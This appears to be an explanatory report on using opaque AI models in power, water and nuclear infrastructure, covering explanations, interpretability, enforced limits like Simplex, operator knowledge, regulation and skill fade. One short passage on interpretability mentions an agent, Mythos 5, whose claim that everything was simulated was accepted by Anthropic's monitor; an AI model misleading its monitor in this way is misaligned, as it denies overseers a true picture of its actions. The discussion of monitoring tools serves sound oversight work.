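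An attribution can also depend on cases that never happen. Perhaps this transformer's fans have never run fast at a normal load, so the training data did not determine the model's estimate of 40 percent for that case. A second model might give the same estimates as this one in every situation that has occurred, but give 10 percent for that case. The same calculation would then assign 45 points to the load and 25 to the fans, reversing their ranking. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion such combinations, so the tools usually rely on approximations as well.

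Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's output whether or not it was correct. They draw on Weick, who described operators acting on an imagined version of the plant, and argue that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for an accurate one. A bar chart that attributes overheating to the cooling system is an example of a plausible explanation. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators of future nuclear plants might receive a simplified rationale for opaque automation's decisions, partly to build their trust. But if the automation is wrong, a rationale that builds trust makes the error harder for operators to catch.

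Kaur and colleagues would prefer systems that encourage doubt, borrowing ideas from high reliability organisations. A system could show past cases with similar inputs but a different outcome. For the transformer, it might show an afternoon when the load was just as high and the fans ran just as fast, but nothing overheated. The operator could then ask what was different that day.

Attributions are more useful to engineers, who have time to test them. If an attribution indicates that a fault classifier relies heavily on one sensor, engineers can disconnect that sensor in a simulation and check how the classifier's output changes. An attribution can also expose a bad input. An operator who sees that a forecast is high mainly because of a temperature reading of 55 degrees knows to check the thermometer, though a simple alarm for impossible readings would have alerted her sooner.

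### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain the mechanism itself. In the transformer's fault classifier, they might look for an internal value that rises and falls with the second harmonic, which conventional relays use to recognise inrush. Finding one would only establish a correlation, so they would then alter that value, leaving the recording unchanged, and see whether the classifier's output changed. If it did, they would have causal knowledge of one part of the model. They still could not predict the model's response to an unfamiliar current without knowing what the other parts do and how they combine.

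Nobody has yet fully explained a large neural network in this way, and some researchers have turned to more limited aims that could be useful sooner. One is to build tools that translate parts of a model's internal activity into text.

Such tools could help monitor agents. For example, one might have given Anthropic's monitor a second source of evidence when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. However, a translation can be fluent and wrong, and an operator cannot check it against the original.

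Translation into text may be less useful for a fault classifier or a pump controller, which works with currents or pressures and may have learned patterns that engineers have no words for. But these models are much smaller than language models and perform narrower tasks, so a company can sometimes do without an explanation.

### Limits instead of explanations

An infrastructure company can instead prove or enforce a limit on what a model does. Suppose that a very small learned controller responds to a fall in water pressure by raising the speed of a pump. If the pressure is *x* bar below its target, the controller raises the speed by this many percentage points:

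3 × max(*x*, 0) − 2 × max(*x* − 1, 0)

An engineer wants to prove that no single step exceeds 5 points, as long as the pressure is at most 2 bar too low. The left-hand term is at most 6 and the other term only subtracts from it, so the answer cannot exceed 6. That is true but not good enough, so she divides the range into pieces:

- From 0 to 1 bar, the left-hand term is at most 3, so the step is at most 3.
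- From 1 to 1.5 bar, the left-hand term is at most 4.5, so the step is at most 4.5.
- From 1.5 to 2 bar, the left-hand term is at most 6 and the other subtracts at least 1, so the step is at most 5.

She has proved the limit for every pressure in the range, including untested ones, without needing to know why the formula changes at 1 bar. Software can do the same for real neural networks, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing six inputs into ten pieces each gives a million combinations, and a large network may be too complex for the method to produce a useful limit. The proof also applies only to the stated range. If the pressure falls 4 bar below target, which is outside that range, this controller raises the speed by 6 points.

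It is often easier to enforce the limit with a line of conventional code that reduces any larger command to 5 points. This works for any input and a network of any size, even after the supplier replaces the model, provided the update doesn't change the limiter. The company should record each time the limiter acts, because otherwise the limiter could hide that the model is getting worse.

Engineers have to choose the right thing to limit. The company needs to limit the total change in a pump's speed as well as each step, because twenty steps of 5 points would take the pump from a standstill to full speed. Software on the 737 MAX could similarly push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing's redesigned version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull.

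Setting such limits takes causal knowledge of the plant, which a company usually understands much better than the model. The limits don't make the model less opaque, so whatever is new about the company's ignorance of it remains, but that ignorance matters less.

Some jobs don't allow a useful limit. A fault classifier has only two outputs, trip and don't trip, and either can be disastrous at the wrong moment. Limits also protect poorly when each command is harmless but the sequence is dangerous, as can happen with an agent. And they don't ensure good performance, since a controller that never runs the pump fast enough to burst a pipe may still leave half the town without water.

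### Two minutes to decide

Mussi and colleagues use the term *Last Time To Decide* for the latest moment an operator can start an action and still have it work. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect in 12 minutes, and the best remedy, raising the output of a power plant on the other side of the line, takes 10. The operator has two minutes to decide. An AI assistant recommends which plant to use and how much to raise its output.

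A good activity display would show her within seconds whether the assistant has already sent any instructions, and what it will do if she does nothing. An attribution might reveal a bad input, but not whether the recommended plant will relieve the line. She can often find that out in time with a conventional grid simulation. Mussi and colleagues note that grid engineers already use simulations to check their own solutions. The simulation tests the assistant's recommendation against the known physics of the grid, which is more useful to her at that moment than an explanation would be.

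If the grid operator does want reasons, they have to be short. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. More information about the advice made their decisions more accurate, but it did not reduce the effects of having less time. Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) cite evidence in *Data in context* that too much information leads to worse decisions, especially under time pressure. The controllers in Cartocci and colleagues' study thought this kind of support would be most useful on demand. That seems sensible for the grid operator too, since she mainly needs reasons when the assistant's advice conflicts with her own judgement.

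The operator cannot use a mechanistic explanation in two minutes. Engineers could have used one months earlier to find a weakness in the model and keep the model out of situations like this, or to build a monitor that now warns her. Enforced limits also help mainly because they are in place beforehand. If the assistant can change the plant's output by only 50 megawatts, and she knows the grid can absorb a mistake of that size, she can let the change begin and reverse the instruction if the flow on the line does not improve.

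When a fault classifier disconnects a transformer, the operator has to decide whether to switch it back on. An explanation could not have helped her stop the disconnection, because the classifier acted in a few hundredths of a second. Afterwards, an attribution method might trace the classifier's decision to an unusual current shape, but that explanation would sound convincing whether or not the transformer was damaged. If a separate conventional relay measured the same current and did not trip, that would be better evidence of a false alarm, though still not proof. Grid companies normally leave a transformer off after this kind of trip until someone has inspected it, and a plausible explanation would be a poor reason to skip the inspection.

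## What do operators need to know about an AI component?

The operator who leaves a transformer off until someone has inspected it needs to know that the fault classifier sometimes trips healthy transformers, roughly how often, and what her company does next. Facts like these are *knowledge for use*, which covers when to rely on a component, how wrong it can be and how to manage without it. She does not need to know how the classifier reached its decision. That is *knowledge of mechanism*, which a mechanistic explanation would provide.

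Operators already work mostly with knowledge for use. Someone who runs a water plant knows the pressure at which a relief valve opens and when a technician last tested it, but probably not why the manufacturer chose that alloy for the spring. The manufacturer's engineers know why, and can work out how the valve will respond to an untested pressure. Nobody can make this kind of prediction for a large learned model, so a company has to build its knowledge for use by testing the model, monitoring it and keeping records. This takes more work than reading a data sheet, and the results go out of date whenever the model or the plant changes.

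### Eight things to know

A company needs eight facts about any AI component, though no one person needs all of them at hand.

| What to know | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the component is for | Operator | She decides whether to use it for the problem in front of her |
| The range of conditions in its training and tests | Supplier, with a short version for the operator | The supplier has the data, but the operator sees today's conditions |
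| Its error inside and outside that range | Engineer | Engineers can test it on the company's own records and turn the result into a safety margin |
| Signs that it has left the range | Operator | She may have only minutes to act on them |
| What else depends on it | Engineer | The answer involves departments that operators rarely deal with |
| When it last changed | Supplier and engineer | The supplier knows about every update, and engineers know which tests to repeat |
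| How to run without it | Operator | She will have no time to look it up |
| Who can diagnose it | Operator | She has to make the call, even if others do the work |

A component's statement of purpose should also list the jobs it is not for, because companies tend to find new uses for software they already own. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of camera software that watches for fires in an auxiliary building. A plant might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, but if that room looks different on camera, the software could miss a fire there.

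Operators need to know the range of conditions an AI component was trained on, described in quantities they can see, such as temperature, demand and which lines are out of service. They also need to know which combinations of conditions the training data covers, because separate limits for each quantity are not enough. For example, a forecasting model's training data may include hundreds of hot days and dozens of public holidays, but no hot public holiday.

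A single error rate can be misleading for a component that raises alarms. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises companies to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model predicts generator failures a month ahead. It monitors 1,000 generators, 10 of which are about to fail, and catches 9 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5 percent of the 990 healthy ones, which is about 50. The supplier can truthfully advertise that the model catches 90 percent of failures and clears 95 percent of healthy machines, yet only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are real. An operator who doesn't know this will order many needless repairs or, after a few months, stop believing the alarms.

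Signs of trouble can appear in a model's inputs, such as a temperature higher than any in the training data, or in its results, such as errors that are all in the same direction for several hours. CISA also recommends teaching staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, a technician may hear that a pump is failing when the model rates it as healthy.

Dependencies are easy to miss. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper describes a nuclear plant that uses AI to decide which maintenance on its turbine it can skip. The turbine is not a safety system, but with less maintenance it may trip more often. Some of those trips will shut down the reactor, and each shutdown puts demands on the reactor's protection systems. An engineer who listed only the equipment connected directly to the model would miss this effect on the protection systems.

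Without the date of the last change, nobody can tell whether the other answers still apply.

Operators need to know how to run without the component, including when to switch it off and when they can safely switch it back on. Engineers should set the threshold for switching it off in advance, so that nobody has to argue about it in an emergency.

A contact who has only test results is little help in diagnosing a fault. The company needs someone who knows the plant and someone who has the training data. It took both to connect the classifier's false trips with newer core steel. CISA wants suppliers to tell customers about any discovery that a product can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the manufacturer had a warning of this kind but did not pass it on.

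### A forecast in a heatwave

An example shows how the list works in practice. All its numbers are invented.

A grid company uses a learned model to forecast demand, and the model predicts a peak of 40,000 megawatts tomorrow. Its average error is 2 percent, or 800 megawatts. The company keeps 2,500 megawatts in reserve, which looks ample because it would cover an average error and the loss of a 1,200-megawatt power station on the same day, with 500 megawatts to spare.

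But the weather service forecasts a high of 42 degrees, and the hottest day in the model's training data was 38. On days hotter than that, the model's average error is 8 percent, or 3,200 megawatts. If the model's forecast is too low by that much, demand will reach 43,200 megawatts. The company has arranged for 42,500 including the reserve, so it will be 700 megawatts short even if every power station works. If it also loses the 1,200-megawatt station, it will be 1,900 megawatts short.

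An average also doesn't show how bad the worst days are. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an average of 800 megawatts means a standard deviation of about 1,000. Demand will then exceed the forecast by more than the entire reserve on about one day in 160. With an average error of 3,200 megawatts, the standard deviation is about 4,000, and demand will exceed the forecast by that much on more than one day in four. The chance in a heatwave is probably even higher, because the forecasts are likely to be mostly too low. For example, a random forest, a common type of model, averages the demand on similar past days, so it can never forecast more than the highest demand in its data.

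The company has no records of 42-degree days, but engineers can estimate the model's error at that temperature by testing a copy on the hottest days they do have. They train the copy on days of up to 34 degrees, use it to forecast the days between 35 and 38, and compare the forecasts with what happened. This shows roughly how large the error is up to four degrees beyond the training data. Customers may behave differently at 42 degrees than they did at 38, so an error of 8 percent is only an estimate, but it is far better than assuming the usual 2 percent.

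The training range gives the operator her earliest warning. The day before, she can compare the weather forecast with the 38-degree limit without knowing anything about the model's parameters. A line of conventional software could make this check for her and mark the forecast as out of range. She can then use the error estimate to plan for a mistake of about 3,200 megawatts instead of 800.

If nobody had told her either fact, she would have to rely on signs in the results. By 11 in the morning, demand might be 900 megawatts above the forecast, with the gap still growing. She would easily notice a gap that large, but she would have fewer remedies left by then because some large power stations take many hours to start from cold.

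Other uses of the same forecast or model could make things worse. The maintenance department may have relied on the forecast to take a 600-megawatt plant out of service for the day. A neighbouring grid company that uses the same model may run short in the same heatwave and have no power to sell. Operators also need to know when the model was last changed. If the engineers tested it on hot days in March and the supplier retrained it in May, the 8 percent figure is for the old version.

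The operator should treat tomorrow as unstudied conditions and replace the model's figure for the peak with a simple estimate of her own. On the hottest day in the records, at 38 degrees, demand was also about 40,000 megawatts, which suggests that the model has added nothing for the extra heat. In hot weather each additional degree has raised demand by about 750 megawatts, so four more degrees would bring it to about 43,000. This is also a guess beyond the data, but she can see the assumption behind it and question it. For example, nearly every air conditioner may already be running at full power at 40 degrees, so that demand rises more slowly after that.

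With the usual reserve, she needs 45,500 megawatts, 3,000 more than the company has arranged. She can order slow power stations to start tonight, cancel the maintenance, buy power from a region outside the heatwave and ask factories to use less in the afternoon. If that is not enough, she can warn the public and prepare short planned blackouts, which are much better than an uncontrolled collapse. If the model turns out to be right, the company will have wasted some money that day.

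A company that used a conventional formula would need the same facts, but its engineers could get some of them by reading the formula instead of testing it.

### What the official texts require

CISA and its partners come closest to covering the whole list, in voluntary guidance for operational technology, meaning computers that control or monitor physical equipment. They advise companies to identify the states in which an AI system can become inaccurate, and to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. They also advise companies to log inputs and outputs, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. Companies are also advised to demand details from suppliers of any AI built into a product, and the ability to turn it off.

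The agencies mostly fit AI into existing safety procedures, but they warn that adding it "inevitably generates new failure states". They encourage companies to explore tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for such equipment. They also suggest that companies first check whether an established technology would do the job.

The three nuclear regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It starts from existing standards, which were not written with AI in mind. A company adding an AI adviser to a reactor's control room would first apply the standards for areas such as control rooms and software. It would then look for gaps where the AI doesn't fit these standards and find another way to manage the risk in each. However, the regulators think AI would change things for operators, because operators can memorise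 the logic circuits they work with and readily notice when one is malfunctioning, but can't do this with a black box.

In October 2024, a month after the joint paper, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides. On a page last updated in November 2026, the NRC says it found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. This doesn't show that AI components can meet the rules, since a rule could apply to learned models even if none of them can satisfy it.

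Some mandatory rules for North American grids also cover part of the list without mentioning AI. NERC requires companies to plan for losing their main control centre and to test the plan every year by running on the backup for at least two hours. A company could easily add the loss of its AI forecaster to the same test.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and creates a new legal category, the *high-risk AI system*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this category includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

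Article 13 of the Act requires suppliers of such systems to provide instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, planned changes, and maintenance, including software updates. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Together the articles cover much of the list, but an operator that can stop a system may still have no way to run without it. A grid company that switches off its forecaster, for example, needs another source of forecasts.

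Neither article applies to infrastructure yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of either article. If a type of system was already on the market before the relevant date, suppliers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design.

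The heatwave forecaster may not count as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. AI used solely for efficiency or optimisation doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could argue that the forecaster only helps to schedule power stations cheaply. A regulator could answer that a blackout at 42 degrees kills people, and the supplier could reply that the reserve is there to prevent a blackout.

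McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines for this category, describes the category as narrow, since a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The guidelines include practical examples, which the Commission does not treat as exhaustive. A company would be unwise to wait for a ruling before finding out how large its forecaster's errors can be.

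A weaker European Union duty already applies. Companies that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asked developers to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and to monitor whether the system stays within them. EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

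Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a trained parameter. EASA therefore proposed *learning assurance*, a set of checks on the data, the training process and the finished model. The agency kept the existing certification system and replaced only the part that doesn't work for learned models, as a regulator would if the problem were a failed safeguard.

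### Exclusion or enforced limits

Some engineers would keep opaque models out of any function that protects people. The joint nuclear paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gives several of their reasons. Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it might fail, and AI can needlessly complicate a straightforward system. The regulators add that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. A long trial can set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary conditions, but protection systems mostly have to work in rare conditions.

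Other authorities agree, at least for some uses. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults, except in the least demanding safety functions. CISA and its partners think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because interpretable models are often as accurate.

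The alternative is *bounded autonomy*, in which a model acts on its own within limits enforced by a simpler system. The nuclear regulators also see merit in this, reasoning that if conventional systems keep a model's outputs within a safe range, people may be able to trust the overall design without trusting the model. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a general design of this kind. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, well-analysed controller as backup. A switching rule hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover.

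Engineers at the water company might set that rule for the pumps as follows, again with invented numbers. The pipes can bear 10 bar. The model's worst possible command raises the pressure by 0.2 bar per second, and the simple controller needs 5 seconds to detect the rise, take over and stop it, so the pressure can climb another 1 bar. The sensor may also read 0.3 bar too low. The simple controller must therefore be set to take over at a reading of 10 − 1 − 0.3 = 8.7 bar.

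The model's behaviour matters too, because every dangerous command is another chance for the backup to fail. If the backup fails one time in 1,000, the pipes are in danger about once every 83 years when the model issues a dangerous command every month, and once every 10,000 years when it issues one every decade. The company therefore needs either some evidence of how often the model will issue such commands or an extremely reliable backup.

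An engineer who wants to keep opaque models out of safety functions could accept this design, because the simple controller performs the safety function. The two sides still disagree about jobs that no simple device can do, or jobs for which no output is always safe.

The fault classifier is one of these. A company could connect it alongside a conventional relay so that either device can trip the transformer. The classifier then cannot stop the relay from responding to a fault, but it can cause extra false trips. If the company instead requires both devices to agree, the classifier cannot add false trips, but it can block a correct one. Neither arrangement rules out both mistakes, and a company with a spare transformer would probably prefer false trips to missed faults.

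Keeping a model out can also lead to deaths. Ordinary railway signals do not detect a person on the track, but a learned model with a camera might. If the company lets the model do nothing except apply the brakes, its worst command is an unnecessary stop, and a person it misses is no worse off than before. The nuclear regulators make a similar point about sealed chambers for handling hazardous material. An AI system that does the handling might spare workers a dose of radiation, with a negligible risk of damaging the chamber.

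The railway argument fails if the company starts to depend on the model, perhaps by running trains faster or telling drivers they no longer have to watch the track. The model then has a safety function that nobody formally gave it. A sensible rule would be to exclude a model from any job where its failure would be serious and neither a person nor a simple device could catch it in time, unless the alternative is clearly more dangerous. But a person counts as a safeguard only if she can still do the job.

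### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation deprives operators of practice, then requires them to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Operators who have mostly watched a machine may also have little sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. By her reasoning, the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people the fewest chances to intervene.

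Later evidence broadly supports her, though some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Forecasting demand is also a mental task, so grid operators could lose that skill sooner than they expect.

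In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have caused the drop, but a fall of about a fifth in a few months is worrying.

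CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills as a risk of AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. They also warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, which would make them an ineffective backup.

Bainbridge suggested that operators practise manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't feasible, in a simulator. The grid company in the heatwave example could work without its AI forecaster one day a month, but its forecasts would be less accurate on those days. If the operators' own forecasts are wrong by 3 percent on average, the typical error rises from 800 to 1,200 megawatts. In mild weather, the 2,500-megawatt reserve is just enough to cover both this error and the loss of a 1,200-megawatt power station.

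Operators will most need this skill during a heatwave, but practising this way then would be reckless, so the company should use a simulator to train them for the hottest days. Some exercises should include a normal-looking forecast that is badly wrong, because operators also need practice at noticing when to stop using the forecast.
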